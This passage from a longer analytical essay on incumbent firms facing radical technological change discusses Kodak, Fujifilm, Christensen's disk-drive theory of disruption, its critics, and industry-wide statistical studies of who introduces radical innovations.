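Investors also judged Kodak by its film. In *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010), Mary Benner of the Wharton School studied how securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, reacted when established companies adopted new technology. She read 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid that analysts at five investment firms wrote between 1990 and 2001. INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010) summarizes the study.

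Between 1990 and 1996 the analysts mentioned APS 144 times and the Photo CD 38 times, but never mentioned Kodak's 1991 professional digital camera. They were consistently positive about the hybrids and critical of digital cameras. When they raised their rating of Kodak's shares, they cited film's performance. Benner found 493 press articles from the same years about Kodak's new digital products.

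An analyst predicting next year's profit could reasonably leave the camera out. At $25,000 each, 974 cameras would have brought in about $24 million over four years, while Kodak spent an average of $700 million a year on research between 1966 and 2006. The enthusiasm for APS is harder to defend, because its sales never repaid the hundreds of millions of dollars the companies spent on it.

In 1992 the analyst Ty Govatos complained that Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography" was losing $200 million to $400 million a year. Kodak kept spending anyway, so pressure from analysts did not stop it from investing in digital technology.

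Pressure from stock analysts may matter more at other companies. In *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, Benner and Ranganathan (2011) compared food companies with photography, telephone and newspaper companies between 2000 and 2007, when the last three industries faced new technology. When analysts' ratings of a firm became more negative, its capital spending tended to fall the next year, and the effect was stronger in the industries facing new technology. Firms that invested heavily despite poor ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks, which usually raise the share price.

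Benner and Ranganathan conclude that pressure from analysts can produce what looks like inertia inside the firm. But the effect on adaptation is uncertain, because capital spending covers old factories as well as new technology. A film company that stopped expanding its film plants in 2002 was adapting, even if it stopped because analysts complained. Analysts may also have lowered their ratings because they foresaw trouble that would have forced the firm to cut spending anyway. Benner and Ranganathan control for changes in revenue, earnings, cash and debt, but those figures may not reflect everything the analysts knew.

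Analysts may have had more influence on Kodak's other businesses. In 1992 Jack Blackstock of the investment bank First Boston said Kodak would be in good shape if it stopped spending cash from film on businesses it was not good at. Over the next four years Kodak gave up chemicals, drugs and most of its copier operations to concentrate on photography. Its debts gave it a strong reason to do so whatever analysts thought. The decision left Kodak more dependent on a market its own forecasters had expected to disappear.

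### Cameras from standard parts

Willy Shih ran Kodak's digital division from 1997 to 2003. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), he argues that digital technology removed the advantages that had made Kodak profitable, and that no amount of commitment could have brought them back.

To make colour film, Kodak coated plastic sheets 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each at an exact thickness, while the plastic moved at 300 feet per minute in the dark. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. Digital cameras used the same semiconductor technology as computers and telephones. Suppliers sold the parts to anyone, and a good engineer could put them together. Kodak invented some of the technology, including a colour filter that almost every image sensor uses, but it could not make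 sensors as cheaply as companies that produced chips in much larger numbers.

Even electronics companies had trouble with products of this kind. Shih notes that Sony lost its lead in colour televisions once standard parts made them easy to design. Kodak, as a newcomer to electronics, had little chance of doing better.

Shih had an obvious interest in showing that the digital division had done its job, but the sales figures support the argument. Kodak led the American market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005. King (2017) notes in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that the company had taken advice from Clayton Christensen, the best-known theorist of why leading firms fail, who praised how Kodak carried out its plan. From the mid-1990s to 2003, Kodak ran digital photography as a separate division, which by Shih's account was free of the old business's assets and practices.

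This was a fairly direct test of whether old routines were the main obstacle. Once Kodak had a division outside those routines, it won a leading share of the market, as the lag explanation predicts. But its profits did not match its market share. The cameras began making money in the second half of 2003, but by then many competitors were driving prices down. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and phones with good cameras soon made a separate camera unnecessary for most people. They also made it easy to share pictures without printing them, which hurt the inkjet business.

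Stephen Waybright, a former Kodak engineer, disagreed with Shih in a comment on the article. Waybright left in 1997, the year Shih arrived, and argued that Kodak had already wasted its best chance by then. He said that engineers could see by 1993 that people would soon send digital pictures over networks to print and share them, but that Kodak wanted to grow digital products only where they would not harm film. He wrote this after the rise of social media, with the benefit of hindsight. Craig McGowan, another former employee, worked in Shih's division and saw no lack of commitment there. If Waybright is right, though, fear of cannibalizing film sales still shaped what Kodak sold in the early 1990s.

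Shih also admits that Kodak's management did not fully recognize how badly digital photography would hurt printing, a mistake unrelated to standard parts. Like Polaroid, Kodak expected customers to keep wanting prints. Industry forecasts in the early 2000s also predicted that people would print more digital pictures, so the belief was still reasonable when Kodak planned its inkjet venture.

### Fujifilm's other uses for film

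Fujifilm faced the same collapse. By Fujifilm's account, demand for photographic film peaked in 2000 and fell to less than a tenth of that level by 2010. Photoxels' *Fujifilm* reprints part of a memoir by Shigetaka Komori, who became the company's president in 2000. That year, film and other light-sensitive materials brought in 60 percent of Fujifilm's sales and two-thirds of its profit, but within four or five years they were losing money.

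Komori cut the photography business and invested in others. For a plan drawn up in 2004, Fujifilm reviewed the technologies it had developed for film and looked for growing markets where it could use them. The skills it lists include coating surfaces with thin, even layers and spreading tiny particles evenly through a liquid. The table shows some products that came out of its work on film and cameras.

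| What Fujifilm had learned to make or do | Other use | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Precise coating | Magnetic tape for broadcasters | 1960s |
| Lenses | Endoscopes, for looking inside the body | 1971 |
| A fire-resistant plastic base for film | Displays in watches and calculators, later flat screens | 1970s |
| Light-sensitive materials | Resists for making chips | 1983 |
| Spreading tiny particles through a liquid | Skin cream | 2007 |

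Most of these uses began decades before film collapsed. Fujifilm had also sold copiers since 1962 through Fuji Xerox, a joint venture with Xerox's British affiliate, and in 2001 it raised its share of that company from 50 to 75 percent. Fujifilm was therefore earning money as Xerox's partner while Kodak competed with Xerox. Komori's decisions may well have saved the company, but a president who had started in 2000 with only film would have had a much harder task.

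Fujifilm did not save itself by winning in digital cameras, which King reports made up about 5 percent of its $21 billion business. The head of Fujifilm said that Kodak had wanted to be a digital company, but that digital was too small a business to support a big company.

Kodak had much of what it needed to do the same. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that it spent a similar share of its sales on research. Since the 1940s it had also made film on an acetate base, the same family of plastics that Fujifilm later sold for screens. In 1991 copiers and drugs accounted for more than two-fifths of Kodak's sales, and by that measure it was at least as diversified as Fujifilm was in 2000. But Kodak gave up those businesses before film sales peaked, while Fujifilm kept its own.

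But Kodak's other businesses were weaker than that comparison suggests. Its copiers made almost no profit, and its drug business came with heavy debt. Kodak had also tried to turn film chemistry into medicines twenty years before Fujifilm bought a drug company in 2008. The same broad strategy failed at Kodak and succeeded at Fujifilm, so reusing film chemistry was not enough by itself.

Kodak's most promising alternative may have been Eastman Chemical, which it spun off at the start of 1994 and which went on to become a major producer of chemicals, fibres and plastics. Shih suggests that keeping it might have led to a different outcome. But Kodak's shareholders received shares in Eastman Chemical in the spin-off, so they could go on owning the chemical business after film collapsed. Keeping the two together might have saved Kodak as a company without making its owners any richer.

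The claim that Kodak had no good option is therefore strong for consumer photography but weak for the company as a whole. Kodak became the top seller of digital cameras in the United States but still could not replace its film profits. Fujifilm survived by relying on other products, which shows that a film maker could survive the decline of film if it had the right businesses in place by 2000. Kodak's most important decisions may have been to buy Sterling in 1988 and to sell businesses in the mid-1990s. Neither decision involved ignoring digital photography, and Kodak sold the businesses partly to pay for its digital work.

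## Christensen's disk drives and the survey of his 77 cases

Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor whose advice Kodak took, argued that leading firms often fail because their managers do what good managers should. They listen to their best customers and invest where the returns look highest, so they neglect a smaller or simpler product that later takes those customers away. He called such a product a disruptive innovation. Mainstream customers find it inferior at first, but it improves until they are willing to buy it.

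Christensen developed the theory from the history of computer disk drives, in a 1993 article, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, and in his 1997 book, *The Innovator's Dilemma*. A friend had told him that disk-drive companies were the fruit flies of business, because they came and went so fast that a researcher could watch several generations.

### Smaller drives for different buyers

Seventeen firms made disk drives in 1976. By 1995, all of their drive businesses except IBM's had failed or been sold. Christensen at first suspected that the technology had moved too fast for them. To test this, he collected the specifications of every drive introduced between 1975 and 1994, and concluded that his suspicion was wrong.

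Established firms led whenever a new technology gave their customers more of what they already wanted. Christensen calls this sustaining innovation, and some of it was very difficult. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, a new version of the part that reads and writes data. About sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four used thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

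The leaders fell behind when drives became smaller. Until the mid-1970s nearly all drives had 14-inch disks and went into mainframes, the largest business computers. Manufacturers first sold most of the smaller sizes to other customers.

| Disk size | First sold | First main buyers | How incumbents responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch | 1978–80 | Makers of minicomputers | Two-thirds of 14-inch makers never launched one, and the rest were about two years late |
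| 5.25-inch | 1980 | Makers of desktop computers | Half of 8-inch makers had launched one by 1985 |
| 3.5-inch | 1984 | Makers of portable computers | 35 percent of 5.25-inch makers had launched one by 1988 |
| 2.5-inch | 1989 | Makers of notebook computers | Conner, a maker of 3.5-inch drives, had 95 percent of the market by the end of 1990 |
| 1.8-inch | 1992 | Makers of portable heart monitors | Entrants held 98 percent of the market in 1995 |

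An incumbent's customers had good reason to refuse a smaller drive. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive for a minicomputer held 60 megabytes and cost $3,000, or $50 per megabyte. A 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, cost $2,000, or $200 per megabyte, and took more than five times as long to find data. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21, fit into a desktop computer, and saved $1,000 for anyone who needed only 10 megabytes.

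Then the small drives improved faster than anyone's needs grew. The capacity of new 5.25-inch drives rose by about 50 percent a year during the 1980s, while the capacity that minicomputer buyers wanted rose by about 25 percent. If a drive holds *S*, customers need *N*, and the two grow at yearly rates *s* and *n*, the drive catches up after

*t* = ln(*N*/*S*) / ln((1 + *s*)/(1 + *n*)) years.

At these rates, a drive with half the capacity that customers need takes just under four years to catch up, and one with a sixth of that capacity takes just under ten. Larger sales also brought costs down. The 8-inch drive was at first more expensive per megabyte than the 14-inch drive but later became cheaper, and by the mid-1980s makers of small mainframes were switching to it. Eventually every maker of 14-inch drives left the industry.

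The 2.5-inch drive was different because an incumbent's existing customers wanted it, so Christensen classes it as a sustaining innovation. Prairietek, an entrant, had nearly the whole market in 1989, but the portable-computer makers who bought Conner's 3.5-inch drives wanted smaller ones, and Conner began making them. Prairietek went bankrupt in late 1991. An incumbent could evidently make a smaller drive when its customers asked for one.

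That comparison is among the better evidence in the book, but Conner was an unusual incumbent. It had shipped its first drive only in 1987, so it may have moved quickly because it was young. The older 3.5-inch makers all had 2.5-inch drives by late 1991, so they may not have been much faster than earlier incumbents, which had trailed by two years.

### Seagate as entrant and as incumbent

Seagate Technology introduced the 5.25-inch drive in 1980. Minicomputer makers did not want it, and it was far from clear that many people would ever need a hard drive on a desk, so Seagate sold to whoever would buy. Desktop computers became an enormous market. In 1989 Seagate bought the drive business of Control Data, which had been by far the largest of the computer makers that also sold drives to other companies.

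In early 1985, two years before Conner shipped anything, Seagate's engineers showed customers working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive, the next size down. Desktop computer makers such as IBM wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next machines, but the prototype offered only 20, at a higher cost per megabyte. The project's manager lowered the sales forecast, and senior executives cancelled the project because they expected the same engineers to bring in more revenue by working on 5.25-inch drives.

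Conner sold $113 million worth of drives in its first year, nearly all to Compaq, which had invested $30 million in the company. Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, after other firms had sold nearly $750 million worth. That year the small drives caught up with what desktop users needed, about when the formula would predict. Seagate sold its new drives to desktop makers, and many of the drives came with a frame to fit them into a space built for the larger size. As of 1991 it had sold almost none to makers of portable computers.

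By 1993 Seagate was a weak third in drives for personal computers, behind Conner and Quantum. In the 1993 article, Christensen agreed with industry observers that buying Control Data's drive business had saved Seagate. Control Data, an older incumbent, had learned through expensive research how to make advanced components, including thin-film heads. Seagate had grown up on cheap, simple drives and knew how to manufacture in large numbers. Together these skills gave Seagate a strong position in drives for engineering workstations.

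Seagate did not overlook the 3.5-inch drive, and its engineers could build one, as could those at other incumbents. In his doctoral thesis, Christensen tested whether established firms got less performance than entrants out of the same components, and found no statistically significant difference. Henderson, by contrast, found that established makers of chip-making equipment did less productive research when an innovation upset what they knew about a product's architecture. However, Christensen's result covers only incumbents that launched a drive. Only a minority of 14-inch makers ever launched an 8-inch drive, and those may have been the firms with the best engineers.

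Fear of cannibalization does not explain the cancelled project very well either. Portable computers were a new use, so most early 3.5-inch sales would have added to the firm's existing sales. Christensen points out that an incumbent can make this fear come true by waiting. If it launches a small drive only to defend itself after such drives have entered its old market, nearly every sale replaces one of its own.

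### How a firm screens out small markets

Several people at Seagate contributed to the cancellation, and each acted sensibly. The marketing staff asked the customers they knew, who answered truthfully. The project manager revised the forecast to match, and the executives compared two forecasts and chose the project with the larger one. Christensen calls this process resource allocation, the way a firm divides money and engineers among projects.

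The leading firms went wrong in choosing whom to ask. In a note to the 1993 article, Christensen cites Robert Burgelman's research on new ventures inside large companies, which found the same difficulty. The salesperson for the existing product usually introduces the new one to customers for testing. This helps the firm improve the new product for its current customers but does little to help it find new ones.

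Firms that rank projects by size also pass over small markets. Suppose a team of engineers can either improve an old drive, which will then sell $40 million a year for five years, or develop a small one, which will sell $10 million in its first year and double its sales every year after that. Over two years, the old drive brings in $80 million and the small one $30 million, so a firm that looks only two years ahead will choose the old drive. Over five years, the small drive brings in more, $310 million compared with $200 million.

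But a firm that looks five years ahead may make the same choice. If there is an even chance that sales of the small drive will grow, and they otherwise stay at $10 million a year, its expected sales are 0.5 × 310 + 0.5 × 50 = $180 million, still less than $200 million. If the chance of growth is 80 percent, expected sales rise to $258 million, so the far-sighted firm switches to the small drive and the other firm doesn't.

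Seagate's behaviour partly fits both descriptions. It began shipping within about a year of Conner's first sales, as a firm waiting for better odds would. But it sold to its old customers and stayed out of the portable market, which suggests that the same people were still consulting the same customers. Another possible explanation is that Compaq had a stake in Conner, so a latecomer may have stood a better chance with desktop makers.

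Christensen noticed that every leading drive maker had once been good at finding new uses for a drive and then seemed to lose the ability. A new firm has no large customers to consult, but if it succeeds, it hires salespeople to look after the customers it has won and starts to judge projects by what those customers would pay. It can then neglect small markets without anyone deciding that they no longer matter. Each choice can be sound even though the firm's procedure for choosing dates from a time when its present customers were the ones worth following.

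Whether this amounts to adaptation lag depends on what evidence the firm had. Seagate's executives argued in 1985 that a 3.5-inch drive could never cost less per megabyte than a 5.25-inch one. There was some reason to doubt this even then, because two earlier generations of small drives had improved quickly and Seagate had built its business on one of them. But two precedents are weak evidence, and a careful manager could have judged that the pattern would not continue. The evidence was much stronger after Conner's first year.

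Christensen's own account makes it hard to use these cases as evidence of adaptation lag. According to Christensen, following the best customers was good management before the small drives arrived, and it continued to help incumbents succeed at sustaining innovations afterwards. Since most changes in the industry were sustaining, the routine was usually right. Its failures look more like occasional errors by a rule that is still worth having, as when a water flea grows armour in a pool without predators, than like the result of an outdated habit. A firm that dropped the rule and chased every small market might have done worse.

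The disk-drive industry was also unusually fast, which makes it hard to generalize from, so Christensen looked at a slow one too. *Disruptive Technological Change in the Mechanical Excavator Industry*, a chapter of his book, describes how makers of mechanical shovels adopted one sustaining innovation after another, including some radical ones. Then hydraulics, which moves the shovel with pumped fluid instead of cables, destroyed almost all of these firms. He says their customers and the economics of their business had led them to ignore it at first. If he is right, a leading firm can fail even when it has plenty of time to respond.

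### Predictions that failed

*How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (King and Baatartogtokh, 2015) describes a case in which Christensen applied his theory to a disk drive before anyone knew its fate. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower wrote that drive makers were ignoring the 1.8-inch size in a way that was "eerily familiar", and suggested that new competitors would displace companies that stayed with 2.5-inch drives. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, publicly disagreed. They replied that Marks was making the mistake they had warned about.

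Marks was right. By 2015 the industry had stopped making 1.8-inch drives and made mostly 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch ones. An incumbent that ignored the 1.8-inch drive in 1995 did what Seagate had done with a smaller drive ten years earlier, but this time it avoided an unnecessary investment.

The sequence from 14 to 3.5 inches includes only sizes that succeeded, so each refusal in it looks like a blunder. Christensen's notes mention other new designs that never became widely used, such as Syquest's 3.9-inch removable drive, which stayed in a small market for back-up storage, and a 14-inch design that Alpha Data tried to sell for more than ten years. He included such designs in part of his 1993 analysis. But to judge whether incumbents were too quick to turn down small markets, one would have to count what they saved by refusing the failures as well as what they lost by refusing the successes.

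Two other cases went against the theory. In 2003 Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. But X-ray tomography and magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound kept only specialized uses, such as scans during pregnancy. Christensen also co-wrote a teaching case about a start-up with a camera as thin as a credit card. Its managers knew they could not beat a large company that chose to compete, and hoped the camera was disruptive enough for large companies to ignore. An established firm noticed it, released a better one, and drove the start-up out of the market.

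### Lepore's criticism and the replies

In June 2014 the Harvard historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker*. According to Slate (2014), the most substantial part of her article reexamined Christensen's main case studies and found facts in each that did not fit his story. Seagate, the best-known victim, was still a leader in disk drives. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes her point that most of the entrants Christensen celebrated no longer existed.

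Christensen's own figures support Lepore on the entrants. Between 1976 and 1995, 129 firms entered the industry and 109 of them failed, or 84 percent. Of the 17 firms already there, 16 failed or sold out, or 94 percent. At the entrants' rate, about 14 of the older firms would have disappeared instead of 16. The gap may be somewhat larger than it looks because the entrants had fewer years in which to fail, but they still did not fare much better than the older firms. Rodime, which developed the first 3.5-inch drive, left the market in 1991, and Seagate later took over Conner.

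Some of the failures depend on how one counts. Christensen writes that of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only Micropolis became a significant maker of 5.25-inch ones. But Shugart Associates, one of the other three, belonged to Xerox and had never made a profit on its hard drives, so the smaller disk did not bring down a healthy business. Quantum missed the 5.25-inch drive almost completely, then merged with a subsidiary it partly owned and rebuilt itself around that subsidiary's 3.5-inch product. Christensen, like most industry observers, treats this as the end of one company and the birth of another, but one could as easily say that an incumbent adapted.

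One notable excavator maker also survived. *A Note about Sources* (Lepore, 2014) lists trade reports from December 2010 on Caterpillar's $8.6 billion purchase of Bucyrus, a shovel maker more than a century old. Bucyrus's survival is consistent with Christensen's claim that almost all the makers of mechanical shovels disappeared, but it counts against the idea that they had no good option.

Lepore's point about Seagate is a stronger objection to the broader claim in the book's subtitle, that new technologies cause great firms to fail, than to Christensen's mechanism. Christensen had said in 1993 that Seagate survived, and had explained why. Seagate could lose ground in personal computers because of how it chose projects and still prosper as a company, much as Fujifilm prospered despite losing the market for film.

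Christensen replied in an interview with *Bloomberg Businessweek*, but did not discuss disk drives. He agreed that people overuse the word "disruption", but Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen* reports that he also called Lepore's article "a criminal act of dishonesty". Lepore had brought up his 2007 prediction that the iPhone would fail. Christensen answered that he had seen it as a sustaining innovation competing with Nokia's phones, when it was a disruptive one competing with laptops. That may describe the iPhone fairly, but if a product can be sustaining or disruptive depending on the comparison, the theory can explain any result unless someone chooses the comparison before the result is known. In Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, Raynor replied that constant questioning had already made the theory more mature, and that critics like Lepore wanted to discredit it rather than correct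 it.

Christensen had given a more considered defence in 2006, when he told academic critics that statistical studies failed to support his theory because their measures were too crude, and that close analysis of cases would bear it out. He has a point, since no one could learn from market shares why Seagate cancelled its prototype. But anyone who picks the cases and interprets them after the fact has a lot of freedom to make them fit the theory. In the same reply, he said he had always assumed that managers should maximize value for shareholders. By that standard, losing market share, or even giving up a market, does not prove that an incumbent was badly managed.

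### Seventy-seven cases and seventy-nine experts

King and Baatartogtokh took up the demand for close case analysis by having 79 experts, including historians, engineers and business professors, judge 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had presented as disruptive innovations in two books. They surveyed and interviewed the experts, and told them only at the end that the study was about disruption. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh recorded the answer that favoured the theory.

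| Feature of the theory | Cases that had it | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving along a trajectory | 53 | 69% |
| They overshot what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| They could have responded | 47 | 61% |
| They floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The seven included Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. If the four features were independent, we would expect about 6 percent of the 77 cases (0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62), or four or five, to have all of them. So the features occurred together only a little more often than chance would produce, even in examples that Christensen and Raynor chose themselves.

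Random mistakes by the experts cannot explain such a low number. If all 77 cases had all four features and experts answered wrongly one time in five, about 41 percent of the cases, or roughly 32, would still have been recorded as having all four. A misunderstanding shared by many experts could explain it, as could a survey criterion that the theory doesn't require.

Overshoot is the most likely candidate. Christensen and Raynor say that incumbents nearly always improve their products faster than customers can use the improvements, which leaves room for something simpler. The experts surveyed rarely agreed that this had happened. Computer animation replaced hand-drawn animation because drawing was expensive, and customers of local computer networks found uses for extra speed as soon as it became available. When asked whether surgeons had overshot their patients' needs before keyhole surgery,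 a doctor wondered what that would mean: "too little risk of death?" However, the experts were judging whether products had improved beyond what *most* customers could use, while a disruptive product needs only some customers who would accept less.

The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, argued that overshoot is a side issue, since a firm can give its customers exactly what they want and still miss a product that will improve. He also argued that the theory applies only to well-run firms that were improving, so the other 24 cases don't test it and should be dropped. The question would then be how many of the remaining 53 incumbents suffered a blow they never recovered from. The four totals alone aren't enough to tell, because anywhere from 24 to 48 of those 53 could be among the firms that floundered, and floundering is milder than what Gans had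 in mind.

Baljir Baatartogtokh answered in a comment that overshoot is central to the books, because it is supposed to explain why incumbents leave part of the market unguarded. That is a fair reading of Christensen and Raynor. The survey is therefore good evidence against the full theory they stated, but much weaker evidence against a reduced version in which the way a firm allocates money makes it slow to enter small markets.

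The question about incumbents' ability to respond was whether they could have created a simpler, cheaper "but profitable" product for people who were not yet customers. An expert might answer no because the margins would have been too thin for a large company. In Christensen's theory, capable firms decline to make such products because the margins are thin, so this answer would count against the theory when it should count in its favour.

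In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, which also has contributions from Bienenstock and Zuckerman, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries and that the theory has more than four elements. With so few experts, many cases must rest on the opinion of one person who already knew the outcome.

### Other reasons the incumbents lost

In 30 cases King and Baatartogtokh concluded that incumbents could not have responded. Some of these conclusions are hard to dispute. American law schools risked their accreditation if they taught too many hours online. A sawmill company had no particular advantage in making plastics. A national post office had little control over its wages or prices and lacked the skills to compete with AOL in email. In cases like these, a firm may have had no good option in the new market, whatever its routines.

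Other firms had costs left over from an earlier time. Bethlehem Steel had promised its workers pensions and health care when trade barriers kept foreign steel out, and it could not afford them once the barriers fell. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, said of saving Bethlehem, "I don't think Christ could have done it." The promises may have been reasonable when managers made them, but they were contracts by the time conditions changed, so managers could not have cancelled them just by changing their minds.

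In at least 40 percent of the cases, larger firms had gained a new cost advantage, which left room for only a few winners. In at least 30 percent, so many newcomers entered that they outnumbered the incumbents. An entrant is then likely to find the best way to do business first, even if the incumbents are just as alert, as in a patent race with many challengers. That could explain part of the disk-drive record. Two years after the first 8-inch drive, four of the six firms making them were entrants, but this count reflects how many firms tried as well as how well each one adapted.

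Some of the experts King and Baatartogtokh interviewed also thought that managers had often chosen well. The director of a research programme on strategy and innovation, asked about small disk drives, said that firms with the right capabilities tended to adopt new technologies, while weaker ones made what they could from a declining business. The director added that "on average, managers make the right choices." An expert from a technical school agreed that Seagate had overlooked the value of the 3.5-inch drive and lost its lead for a time, but thought that Seagate and its competitors usually responded well to supposedly disruptive threats.

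A few cases look more like lag. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed a rival's boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts to sell frozen beef had failed. They were applying a lesson from experience to a product it no longer fitted. A historian of the industry said that they later realized how badly they had misjudged it. To date the start of the lag, we would need to know when they first saw that customers were buying the rival's beef and what they did about it.

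King and Baatartogtokh would keep the theory as a warning against this kind of short-sightedness, but not as a forecast of what most firms will do. Their percentages can't be used to predict that either, because Christensen and Raynor picked the 77 cases as examples of disruption. Predicting it would require following every firm in an industry, which King had already begun to do with Chris Tucci in two papers that the Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* dates to 1999 and 2001.

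## Statistical studies of incumbents across whole industries

Studies of whole industries give a better idea of how often incumbents fail than studies of famous failures alone. The answer depends a good deal on what the researcher counts.

Igami collected data on 178 disk drive makers for 1977 to 1999 from a trade publication, the *DISK/TREND Reports*. Over four changes of disk size, only about half of the major incumbents ever made the next size. Those that did were about two years later than entrants, and the rest gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank. Igami argued that much apparent inertia may be an effect of cannibalization.

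There is no matching figure for entrants. A company counts as an entrant only once it makes the new drive, so every entrant adopts by definition. An electronics firm that considered making 3.5-inch drives but decided against it is missing from the comparison.

King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, used the same publication and reported a figure more favorable to incumbents. Eight of the ten largest drive makers in 1995 had entered the industry with an earlier disk size, and five of those eight had started with 14-inch drives. The other two of the ten were Conner, which had funding from Compaq, and Samsung.

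Both counts can be right, because most entrants fail too. Suppose an industry has 10 incumbents and 40 entrants, and half of the incumbents but only a tenth of the entrants survive. That leaves five incumbents and four entrants. Tracking the original incumbents shows that half of them failed, while counting only the survivors shows that most are incumbents.

Across the economy, incumbents seem to contribute more to growth by improving their own products than firms do by displacing each other's. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) inferred this from job statistics in *How Destructive is Innovation?*. Firms less than five years old employ a modest share of workers, and very large job gains and losses at individual firms are rarer than they would be if displacement dominated. The evidence is indirect, since job figures don't show which product replaced which.

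### Changes that make old skills obsolete

In *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Tushman and Anderson (1986) argued that a discontinuity's effect on incumbents depends on what it does to their skills. A competence-enhancing change builds on what firms in the industry already know. For example, cement makers could run Edison's long kiln using their knowledge of earlier rotary kilns. A competence-destroying change makes that knowledge obsolete, as quartz watches did with the skills of mechanical watchmakers.

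Tushman and Anderson expected competence-destroying changes to bring in new firms and drive out old ones, and competence-enhancing changes to strengthen existing leaders. They found support for this in airlines, cement and minicomputers. But airlines never went through a competence-destroying change, so they could test that part of the theory only in cement and minicomputers.

*Radical Innovation* (Utterback, 1993) applied the distinction to 46 discontinuities from many industries and recorded whether each came from an established firm or an outsider.

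| Effect on existing skills | Established firm | Outsider | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed them | 4 | 23 | 2 | 29 |
| Enhanced them | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| All discontinuities | 12 | 27 | 7 | 46 |

The first two rows total 14 innovations from established firms, but Utterback's overall count is 12, so a few cases must have been hard to classify. Either way, outsiders introduced most of the changes that destroyed skills and a minority of those that enhanced them.

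Utterback also considered whether the product was assembled from parts, like a television, or uniform, like glass, and whether the innovation expanded the market. Outsiders introduced five of the six innovations that destroyed skills, involved an assembled product and expanded its market. Established firms introduced seven of the eight innovations that had none of these features. The source of the remaining innovation in each group was unclear. Utterback doubted that such a clean split would appear in a larger and more representative sample.

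The sample consists of cases that other researchers had studied, including Henderson and Clark's aligners, and many of these drew interest because they upset an industry. Hindsight may also have affected the labels. Anyone who knows that an outsider brought in the ballpoint pen may be quicker to decide that it made fountain-pen skills worthless. But Utterback did not label the changes simply by who won. He classed the electric typewriter as competence-enhancing although it came from an outsider, IBM, and the float process for making glass as competence-destroying although it came from an established glassmaker.

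Outsiders' success with competence-destroying changes doesn't show that incumbents suffered from adaptation lag. If a change makes a firm's skills worthless, the firm has no advantage in the new technology and may sensibly leave it to others. It may also do well by entering late. Utterback notes that Apple was four years ahead of IBM with the personal computer, yet IBM sold more personal computers than any other company in both 1986 and 1991, according to market figures that Igami reproduces.

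### Who introduces radical products

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested the common belief that incumbents rarely introduce radical innovations. They began with 49 kinds of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They identified 93 significant innovations in the histories of these products since 1850 and found reliable records for 64. Three experts rated how much each innovation's technology differed from the previous product's and how much more the innovation offered customers. Fifty-three innovations scored high enough on both to count as radical.

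Chandy and Tellis credited each innovation to the first firm that sold it and called that firm an incumbent if it was already selling the previous generation of the product. Their percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Period | Incumbents | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before World War II | 8 (27%) | 22 (73%) |
| After World War II | 17 (74%) | 6 (26%) |
| Whole period | 25 (47%) | 28 (53%) |

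Large firms' share of radical innovations rose similarly, from 17 percent before the war to 74 percent after it. Chandy and Tellis suggest that this happened because newer technologies demanded more money and expertise, and because many large companies had reorganized into divisions that could compete with one another. Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, launched the first quartz watch in 1969 after a contest between two of its divisions, each with its own research, design and factories.

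The watch industry also shows why the count is a poor measure of how incumbents fare. Société Suisse pour l'Industrie Horlogère, another leading maker of mechanical watches, adopted quartz so late that its market position had already weakened considerably. In the table, quartz counts as a success for incumbents because one of them was first. If one of ten incumbents introduces a new product and the other nine miss it, the method records only an innovation by an incumbent.

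Chandy and Tellis also point out that large firms never made up more than a quarter of one percent of American manufacturers, so their share of radical innovations is far out of proportion to their number. But most small manufacturers make things like bread or furniture and never attempt radical innovation, so a fairer comparison would count only firms that tried. The post-war sample is also small. With 17 cases out of 23, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths.

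The study is still good evidence that incumbents can produce radical innovations, but it cannot show how quickly a typical incumbent responds when another firm introduces one.

### Estimating the motives of disk-drive makers

The two-year gap in disk drives could reflect cannibalization, higher costs or slow routines. To estimate how much cannibalization contributed, Igami built a model of the industry and removed one motive at a time. The model covers only the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly.

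Igami began by estimating demand from prices and sales. In the 2013 draft, the estimates imply that a buyer would pay about $280 more for a 3.5-inch drive than for a 5.25-inch drive of the same capacity, and about $250 more for twice the capacity. They also show how many buyers would switch from one size to the other if prices changed, and therefore how many sales of its old drives an incumbent would lose by selling new ones.

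Igami next estimated costs, which the trade reports do not give, by assuming that each firm chose its output to maximize profit, given its rivals' output. Under that assumption, the price of a drive and the demand for it imply what it cost to make. Igami could then use demand and costs to calculate the profit each kind of firm would earn in any year, for any number of competitors.

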